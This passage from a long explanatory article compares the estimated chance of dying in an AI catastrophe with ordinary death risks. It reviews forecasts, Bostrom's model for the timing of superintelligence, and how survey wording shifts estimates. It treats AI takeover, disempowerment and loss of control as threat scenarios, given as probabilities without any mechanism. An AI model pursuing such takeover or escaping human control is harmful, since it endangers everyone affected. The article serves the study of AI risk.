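| 85 | 5.7% | 0.05% to 0.5% | 69% |

The risk of dying from AI varies little with age, except among the very old, who may die of other causes first, while the risk of dying from all other causes rises about seventyfold between ages 25 and 85. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, a 25-year-old is about ten times as likely to die from AI as from all other causes combined. The two risks are equal for people in their late fifties, and an 85-year-old is twelve times as likely to die from other causes as from AI.

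At the expert panel's rate, the risk of death from AI is lower than the risk from all other causes together at each of these ages. It could still be higher than the risk from heart disease or cancer for the youngest group, since each of those accounts for only part of the group's 1% risk of death. For children, the risk from AI might exceed that from all other causes together. The panel's range runs from 0.008% to 0.08% a year, and 14 in 100,000 Americans aged 5 to 14 died in 2025, or 0.014%.

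Risk also varies widely among people of the same age. The US National Cancer Institute's *About the Interactive Risk Charts* gives the example of a 60-year-old Black man who has never smoked. His chance of dying in the next ten years is 2.8% from coronary heart disease and 13.6% from all causes. A 10% risk from AI would be more than three times his coronary risk, while the expert panel's figure would be at most about a third of it. If he smoked, his ten-year risk of death from any cause would be 36.5%, about 23 percentage points higher. That increase is more than twice Hubinger's 10%, and unlike the risk from AI, it is partly under his control.

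### Car crashes

The best-known comparison of this kind uses road deaths. The publisher's description of *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, by Australian member of parliament Andrew Leigh, puts a typical US resident's odds of dying in a catastrophe at 1 in 6. That is fifteen times their odds of dying in a car crash and thirty-one times their odds of being murdered. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *What’s the worst that could happen?* makes the same claim about the typical Australian, and explains that the 1 in 6 is the chance that humanity "could be wiped out in the coming century".

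The comparison measures the risk of catastrophe over a century but the risk of a fatal crash over a lifetime, and most people alive today won't live to the end of the century. This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because the catastrophe is also more likely in a given year. A 1 in 6 chance over a hundred years is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.18% a year, which equals the US death rate from cancer and is about thirteen times the rate for fatal crashes. For a 45-year-old American, the remaining lifetime risk of the catastrophe is 6% or 7%, much less than 1 in 6, but the remaining risk of a fatal crash has also shrunk.

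A bigger problem is that the 1 in 6 figure covers nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers as well as AI, so it can't show that AI is deadlier than driving. It also matches Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophes, which include the permanent collapse or subjugation of humanity as well as extinction. Some of those outcomes would leave many people alive, so the typical resident's risk of death would be lower than 1 in 6.

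Fortune (2016) reported a similar comparison five years before Leigh's book. It took a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from the Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, and converted it to 9.5% over a century. It compared this with an American's chance of dying in a crash, which it put at 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. (The article gives 1 in 120 as 1.2%, but it is 0.8%.) If the 0.1% is right, extinction in a given year is still about nine times as likely as an American's death in a crash.

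*AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*, an undated blog post by the company AE Studio, makes several errors in comparing AI with other risks. It cites odds of about 30% that AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs by 2100, and says this far exceeds the odds from conventional risks. But the 30% assumes that a catastrophe occurs. If the chance of any catastrophe were 10%, the chance of one caused by AI would be 3%. The post also attributes about 20% of all deaths to heart disease and cancer, roughly half their true share. Finally, it claims AI is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as likely as an erratic driver to kill the reader. The lifetime odds of dying in a crash are 1 in 101, so 100 times that risk would mean near-certain death, and 1,000 times would be impossible.

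### "My Most Likely Reason to Die Young"

A 23-year-old man in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, made a more careful attempt in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022). "X-risk" is short for existential risk. He wanted to show that AI matters to people alive now, whatever they think about distant generations.

He took the chance that artificial general intelligence arrives in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He multiplied it by 7.9%, the chance of an existential catastrophe if such AI exists, which came from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Adding up the years to 2052 gave him a 3.7% chance of dying from AI, which implies a chance of about 47% that the technology arrives by then. British life tables gave a 5.3% chance that a man of his age dies of something else within the same thirty years. AI's share of his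 risk of dying young was therefore

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%.

He estimated that AI was less likely to kill him than all other causes combined, but more likely than any one of them. He reckoned that no single other cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths, so the largest would have at most a 1.3% chance of killing him, well below the 3.7% for AI.

He wrote that the figures were probably biased upwards because nearly everyone who had studied the question seriously was already worried about it. But his own guess was higher than the estimates in the reports he used. He put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if general AI is built, and thought there was a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040. Those two numbers alone give a 12.5% chance of catastrophe by 2040, more than twice his risk of dying from everything else over the full thirty years.

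Readers found several problems with the spreadsheet. One of them, nostalgebraist, pointed out that it ignored competing risks. It discounted ordinary deaths by the chance that the author had survived until then, but not deaths from AI, so it counted some AI deaths in futures where he had already died. The author replied that he had copied the yearly figures from Cotra's spreadsheet and that the difference was small. The copying doesn't answer the objection, because Cotra's figures don't depend on whether he is alive, but he was right that the difference is small. At most 5.3% of his possible futures end early through other causes, so the correction can't take the 3.7% below 3.5% or the share below about 40%. The correction would be much larger for a man of 80.

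Nostalgebraist also objected to counting only early deaths. People who die young are more likely to be killed by something like a bus than by Alzheimer's disease, but dying young is unlikely, so this is no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's. The calculation would suit someone who valued every year until 2052 equally and later years not at all. The author largely agreed, and had already written that over a long enough period the chance of dying naturally rises to 100% while the chance of dying from AI stops at 7.9%. But he defended the focus on early death because it takes away more years of life. Someone who avoids being killed by a bus at 23 probably has sixty years left, while someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. Both points are valid, and the 41% is a fair answer to a narrow question, but it is eleven times the estimated chance of being killed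 by AI.

Another reader pointed out that Carlsmith's 7.9% covers existential catastrophes rather than deaths. His main concern is disempowerment, which people might survive. The author left the 3.7% unchanged. If half of humanity died on average, as Ryan Greenblatt has guessed for an AI takeover, the risk of death would be about 1.9% and AI's share about 26%. The title's claim would still hold, since 1.9% is more than 1.3%, but it would be false if fewer than about a third of people died.

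The post compared AI only with ordinary causes of death, and one reader asked about nuclear war. The reader assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a British person would die in one. Over thirty years, that gives a risk of death of nearly 6%, higher than the risk from AI and the risk from all natural causes. The author said he was surprised because he had been thinking of estimates for extinction, in which AI is the largest risk. But a war that kills half the country is as bad for each person it kills as one that kills everybody. He added a warning to the post, whose title is wrong if the reader's numbers are right.

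The hardest objection to answer was about uncertainty. A reader suggested that the AI figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, and thought even that range far too narrow for something so speculative. AI's share of the risk would be about 6% if the figure were 0.37%, and 87% if it were 37%. The reader concluded that nobody could justify calling AI the most likely cause. The author replied by asking what it would mean to put error bars on a probability, which already expresses uncertainty, and argued that error bars can make made-up numbers seem more rigorous than they are, and that people still have to act on their best guess.

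He has a point that someone choosing between two precautions needs one number for each danger, however uncertain. But the title ranks the dangers, and that ranking reverses if the AI figure is about two thirds lower. Informed people differ by more than that, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight. Repeating the calculation with the 2026 expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 gives a 25-year-old American a 0.2% to 2% risk of dying from AI, against about 4.8% from everything else. AI would then account for between 4% and 30% of the total risk.

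A related complaint was that the post's chart put counted deaths alongside judgements about something that has never happened. The author answered that the life tables are forecasts too, because they assume that today's death rates will hold for thirty years, without medical breakthroughs, great wars or worse pandemics. He thinks the AI numbers are less reliable, but that the difference is one of degree.

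Recent statistics partly support him. The US death rate for people aged 25 to 34 fell by a quarter, from 148.1 per 100,000 in 2023 to 111.1 in 2025. For a life table based on constant death rates, that is a large error, but it is tiny compared with a factor of ten. New causes of death can lead to larger errors. Life tables in 2019 did not include Covid-19, which WHO estimates directly killed 5.3 million people in 2020 and 9.4 million in 2021, when it was the leading cause of death in the world. By 2023 it had dropped to fourteenth.

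## Deaths AI might prevent, and the effect on life expectancy

Comparing the risk of death from AI with today's death rates from heart disease or cancer assumes that those rates won't change, but AI may lower them. If AI leads to much better medicine, people could face a high risk of dying in a catastrophe it causes and still live longer on average.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave of LEAP, held from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The experts again gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Their median forecasts are below.

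| | In 2023 | Forecast if AI progress is slow | Forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, worldwide | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| Life expectancy, United States | 79 years | 85 years in 2100 | 95 years in 2100 |

Life expectancy in a given year here means how long people would live on average if that year's death rates lasted for their whole lives. It rose by about 13 years in the United States between 1946 and 2023.

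Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because people mostly die of them where health systems are weak and incomes low. Several replied that AI might reduce poverty. Many expected life expectancy to rise more for richer Americans than for poorer ones. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live much longer than Americans, so the United States could gain years just by catching up.

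The same panel's forecasts of catastrophe allow a rough comparison between the deaths that rapid AI progress might cause and those it might prevent. In the ninth wave, the median chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 4 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which amounts to at least 33 million more expected deaths. Rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths from the three diseases if the gap in deaths between the two scenarios grew steadily from 2030 to 2050.

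But those diseases cause only about 4% of the world's deaths. To prevent 33 million deaths over the twenty years, AI would have to reduce deaths from all causes by an average of 2.7%, which a serious advance against heart disease or cancer could achieve. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the reduction would have to be about 27%. Comparing numbers of deaths also overstates the medical benefit relative to the harm of a catastrophe, because many people saved from heart disease or cancer would be old and die of something else fairly soon, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages.

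### A simulation of one person's future

The young man in Britain who calculated in 2022 that AI was his most likely reason to die young used life tables that don't account for future falls in death rates. In *Immortality or death by AGI* (2023), another pseudonymous writer, born in 2001 and living in the United States, allowed for a cure for ageing.

The author used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same situation many times with random draws and counts how often each outcome occurs. Each run begins with a random arrival year for artificial general intelligence, drawn from a curve with a median of 2034 that the author fitted to Metaculus forecasts. Until that year, the simulated person faces the death rates in the US actuarial table for men. When general AI arrives, it either kills everyone or does not. The author chose the odds of survival, which rise the later AI arrives, up to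 a maximum of 98%. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that a cure for ageing eventually follows, after an average delay of five years.

| How the author's life turns out | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Dies before general AI arrives | 10% |
| Dies because of AI | 35% |
| Survives the arrival of AI, but no cure for ageing ever comes | 11% |
| Survives the arrival of AI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
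| Lives to see a cure for ageing | 43% |

Ordinary causes of death account for 22% of these endings (10% + 11% + 1%), and AI for 35%. In the other 43% of the runs, a cure removes most ordinary causes, though accidents and violence would remain. If death rates stayed fixed instead, ordinary causes would eventually kill nearly everyone AI did not.

The 35% depends heavily on the author's pessimism. General AI arrives within the author's lifetime in 90% of the runs, so the inputs imply a 39% chance that it kills everyone when it arrives. The author also tried more conventional inputs, with a median arrival date of 2056 and a risk that starts at 15% in 2023 and falls to 1% by 2060. These lowered the chance of dying from AI to between 1% and 4% for most people.

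The medical inputs have even less support. The author chose the 80% "without much thinking about it". A commenter called the five-year delay "an extremely wild claim", because researchers have barely managed to slow ageing in parts of the body and must wait for people to age to test a treatment. A longer delay would matter less to the author than to older people, because someone in their thirties when AI arrives can probably wait decades for a cure. If no cure came, the 43% would fall to zero.

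The author warns against concluding that AI should arrive sooner. Speeding it up would help in some of the 10% of runs in which the author dies too early, but would also leave less time for safety work, which would increase the 35%. The author thinks safety work and healthy living are better choices even for most purely selfish people.

### Bostrom's argument from life expectancy

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for his warnings about human extinction, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because the patient is also in danger without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine changes a great deal.

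His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

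(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. One reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises even at risks up to 97% under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

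His later models add the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's wait lowers it by more, and fewer of the people who die during the wait would have survived a launch, so the best wait is 9.4 years.

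Bostrom then drops the assumption that people value every future year equally. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth 32.6 years and the 40 years are worth 18.2, so a successful launch is worth 1.8 times as much as never launching, instead of 35 times. He also considers the possibility that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours launching earlier.

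Finally, he counts each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Twice as much life is then worth about 1.7 times as much. The table applies his formulas to the choice between now and never, and gives the waiting times he finds best when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

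| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

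If the risk today were 5%, the best wait would be zero in all four rows. In the last row, where the risk starts at 50%, the chance that everyone dies is still 21% at launch, even after the best wait.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after general AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. The best date for deployment also differs between people. If the only choice were between now and never, and with a 3% discount rate, someone with six years left to live could accept a risk of up to 84%, compared with up to 34% for someone with sixty years left.

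### Doubts about the medical assumptions

Bostrom told a reader who complained about the 1,400 years that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. With discounting, the exact number hardly matters, because even an endless life would raise the highest acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%.

The limit depends much more on whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all. Bostrom calculates that if success added only 20 years, the 97% limit would fall to 33%. If it added ten years, which is the difference LEAP's experts forecast between slow and rapid progress, the limit would be 20%, or 9% with a 3% discount rate. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is above that 9% limit.

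The experts' median forecast of life expectancy in 2100, 95 years, is hard to reconcile with a cure for ageing, even though it assumes that AI matches or surpasses the best humans seventy years earlier. The experts may be too cautious, since they were not asked to assume superintelligence. But Bostrom's 97% and the 43% in the 2023 simulation both depend on far more medical progress than the median expert expects.

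LEAP's forecasts also don't much support the idea that life will become twice as good. The world's average score for life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are mostly only 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advances. One of Bostrom's readers feared that the people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and another asked why anyone should assume that the new treatments would reach more than a few billionaires.

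Other readers objected that medicine could also advance without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI, and that Bostrom had not estimated how likely this was. He had, however, tested how such advances would change the best length of pause before launching AI. In one scenario, general AI is available now and launching it carries a 50% risk. The best pause is 1.3 years at ordinary death rates, but 6.3 years if medicine has already cut them to the level he expects from superintelligence. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens it to 14.9 years.

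In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early. This only partly answers the objection. His tests show how far improved medicine would shift the best date, but he doesn't estimate how likely that improvement is, so it is unclear how much the main results should change.

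### Consent and people not yet born

A failed launch of superintelligence would kill even people who had refused the risk, whereas a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life. Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, criticizes him in *Full speed ahead!* for not mentioning consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

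Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from a reader. He wrote that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds, and that the same analysis can inform a decision about AI, no matter who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide or what would happen to people who said no.

Bostrom's models also count only people who are alive today. The only loss from extinction in the models is the remaining years of those people's lives, even though extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom told one reader that he does not endorse this view as a complete account of what matters, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. Another critic objected that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have risked everything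 for very small chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people in the distant future. The critic disagreed, citing climate policy and plans to store nuclear waste for centuries.

Even modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. A reader rebuilt the first waiting model and assumed people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People would still have an average of 1,008 years to live, down from 1,120. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case. The reader also found an error in one of Bostrom's tables, which gives a wait of 14.3 years where his formula gives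 31.4.

People who care about future generations might still accept some risk from AGI, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, and worried that better safety techniques might therefore lead them to deploy AGI sooner.

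## How wording and choice of respondents change the estimates

A comparison between AI and heart disease depends on the estimated chance that AI causes mass death, which depends partly on the question's wording and who answers it. Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving similar people different versions of a question, and the effect of who answers by giving different groups the same version.

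### Small changes of wording

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in its 2023 survey by asking each AI researcher one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. One used plain wording, one specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and one set a limit of 100 years. The table gives the results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
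|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Plain, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general. It would be inconsistent to give the first a 10% chance and the second a 5% chance.

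Each researcher saw only one of the three questions, so the survey doesn't show that any of them made this mistake. Two separate groups can produce medians in the wrong order even if everyone in both groups is consistent.

Rounding makes the difference look larger than it is. A researcher who answers 5% rarely means to rule out 4% or 7%, but so few people choose a number between 5% and 10% that a small shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The share who gave 10% or more differed by only four percentage points between the plain wording and the wording about control, but that was enough to double the median.

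Still, chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The means were in the same order in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, at 15.7% and 20.5%, though only about 150 people answered each version. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

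Adding the deadline made less difference, lowering the mean by less than two percentage points and leaving the median unchanged. Either researchers place nearly nine tenths of the risk within the next century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

The gap is larger between two questions that nearly all the same people answered. When researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one 9% on average. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the average across the three wordings was 16.6%. We might have expected the first figure to be higher, because the five-outcome question assumed that machines will one day do every task better than people, and because outcomes other than extinction can also be extremely bad.

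Some researchers may think disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad. The question format probably matters too. People who must divide 100% among possible outcomes see the good ones on the same screen and have to leave room for them, while people asked only about extinction aren't reminded of the good outcomes.

Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and they put it 17 years away. It asked others for the probability that this would happen by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gave both equal weight. Any personal risk of death calculated from arrival dates, like the one the young man in Britain worked out in 2022,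 is uncertain for the same reason.

### The complaint that the questions are alarmist

Some AI researchers think the survey's questions lead to higher estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to having to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

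That assumption can't explain the high figures for extinction, because the direct questions about extinction didn't include it. The five-outcome question did include it and produced the lowest mean.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or over what period. The wording about losing control gives a vague cause, and it drew higher estimates than the plain wording. A precise scenario might have drawn lower estimates, but nobody has tested this on the same group.

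Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers about existential risk, because it is important to know whether most of them consider it a concern. She told TIME that without such surveys, people would probably be more wrong about researchers' opinions, because "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" give quite a different picture. This is a good reason to ask the question, but asking it may still inflate the answers.

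Asking people about a very small probability may well raise their estimate of it. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the Forecasting Research Institute, people usually treat such a probability as if it were zero, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. If so, the problem affects forecasting tournaments as well as surveys, and better wording may not remove it, since the only way to learn someone's probability is to ask.

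### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found by far the largest of these effects in an experiment. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it asked 912 college graduates about the same disasters it had put to the experts and superforecasters. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The Institute's Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that at first he wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking the experts and superforecasters.

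The Institute then went back to the same people with a list of ten events and their true probabilities, such as a coin toss coming up tails (1 in 2), a person eventually being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time participants had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, with examples |
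|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
| From any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower in the second format. The typical participant given that format thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity as a given baby was to become president.

The Institute changed both the unit and the examples at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The unit alone may have some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to convey that a risk is tiny may therefore feel that 1% is small enough when giving a percentage, but choose much longer odds than 1 in 100 when giving odds. Risks below 1% are also awkward to write as percentages because they need decimals.

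The examples probably mattered more. When the Institute repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, several participants chose the lowest probability that was left. Karger said they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

Many participants seem to have started with a rough opinion, such as "very unlikely", and turned it into a number using whatever scale they were given. Public figures do this too. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and, when pressed for a number, put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

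When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. There is some reason to expect a smaller effect on them, because both groups were willing to give very small numbers in the tournament. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million among superforecasters and 1 in 5,000 among experts. Their higher figures for 2100 therefore can't simply be the result of not thinking of anything below 1%.

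The AI researchers in the 2023 survey are harder to assess, because they answered once, without discussion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says a similar effect "might apply at some scale" but suggests that the researchers' training in numbers would reduce it. It adds that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so a list of rare events would probably not have lowered the estimates drastically. This last argument is weak, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about AI risk.

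Even a much smaller effect would change the comparison with ordinary causes of death. If the examples reduced the researchers' 5% estimate only a hundredfold, the chance of extinction or disempowerment within a century would be 0.05%. That is about 1 in 200,000 a year, far below an American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash. AI Impacts could measure the examples' effect by showing the list to a random half of its next sample.

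Karger's team has also begun to compare formats using risks with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. A format that produces accurate answers about those risks would be a better choice for questions about extinction, though it might not work as well for an event without precedent.

### One worry instead of a probability

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. They sorted 3,718 answers into categories, placing some answers in as many as three.

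| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The team criticises AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had special access to it. The team argues that asking them for the probability of extinction reveals little about their uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns.

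Only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk, while about half of those in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. These results are compatible because a person can leave a risk unnamed and still think it has a 5% chance of happening. Someone who thinks AI is already spreading misinformation may worry about that every day and about extinction only when a survey brings it up.

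The two surveys even had similar results on misinformation. When AI Impacts asked researchers about eleven worrying scenarios, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count. The answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went into a separate category for unspecified safety fears. Adding that category to those for alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers may appear in more than one category. That is still a small minority. But the categories don't separate mass death from lesser harms, and "malicious use" could cover anything from fraud to an engineered virus.

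Open questions avoid suggesting answers to respondents, but asking for one main worry doesn't show how likely they consider their other worries. The London survey is good evidence that extinction isn't what most AI researchers think of first, but it gives almost no indication of whether they would put its probability at 0.1% or 10%.

### Predicting what other people will think

In an early question to LEAP, its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress from 2025 to 2030. The Institute wanted to score the answers later, even if people still disagreed in 2030 about which scenario had come true, so it asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one at that point. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had not asked for the chance.

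The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two aren't the same. Suppose a panelist puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction of the panel's vote is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%,

which is well above the 23% she believes. The best answer even depends on the scoring rule. The Institute penalises the square of the error, which makes 35% the best choice. If the penalty simply grew in line with the error, she would do better to answer 20%.

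A footnote in the Institute's report added to the confusion by describing the question in yet another way, as the probability that the panel would choose rapid progress. titotal argues that if the report's writers mixed up the versions, many panelists probably did too. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one participating superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what the experts believed.

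Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow-progress scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, so people who expected less had no option to choose. Respondents may also take the options as a guide to what counts as a normal answer.

The Institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design, arguing that a stubborn panelist might call any outcome "rapid" but could still usefully predict what the others would choose. He also said the problem didn't greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but would have asked for the probability directly and added a second question for scoring. That seems the better design, because the panel is most interesting for what its members believe.

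The error has little effect on estimates of mass death, because the Institute asked separately and directly about the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The 23% figure for rapid progress is needed only to combine the panel's estimates for 2050, which are 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress. If all other progress is treated as slow, the combined estimate is 1.9%. It would be 1.4% if the true chance of rapid progress were 10%, and 2.4% if it were 35%.

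### Who answers

The people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the AI researchers replied, so the average for everyone the team contacted is

0.15 × (mean of those who replied) + 0.85 × (mean of those who didn't).

The mean answer to the plain wording was 16.2%. If the people who didn't reply would have said 8% on average, the mean for everyone would be about 9%. AI Impacts looked for signs that the two groups differed and found nothing that would change the results much, but the mean for everyone depends mostly on the people who didn't reply.

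Low response rates are normal for large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically had response rates of around 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, offered no payment and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Their final data include 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They accept that the people who wanted to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

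Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who ignored AI Impacts' survey invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract people who get less e-mail or are keen to be heard, and therefore more junior researchers. She also criticised the team for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers there may worry more about present harms than about extinction, but without asking them it is hard to say how much their answers would have changed the result.

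Respondents' professional community can affect estimates more than the response rate does. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100, five times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. In the London survey, 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Someone who surveys a group where more people expect such AI will therefore find more concern about extinction, even with the same question.

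*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models to the plain wording. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models gave loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive.

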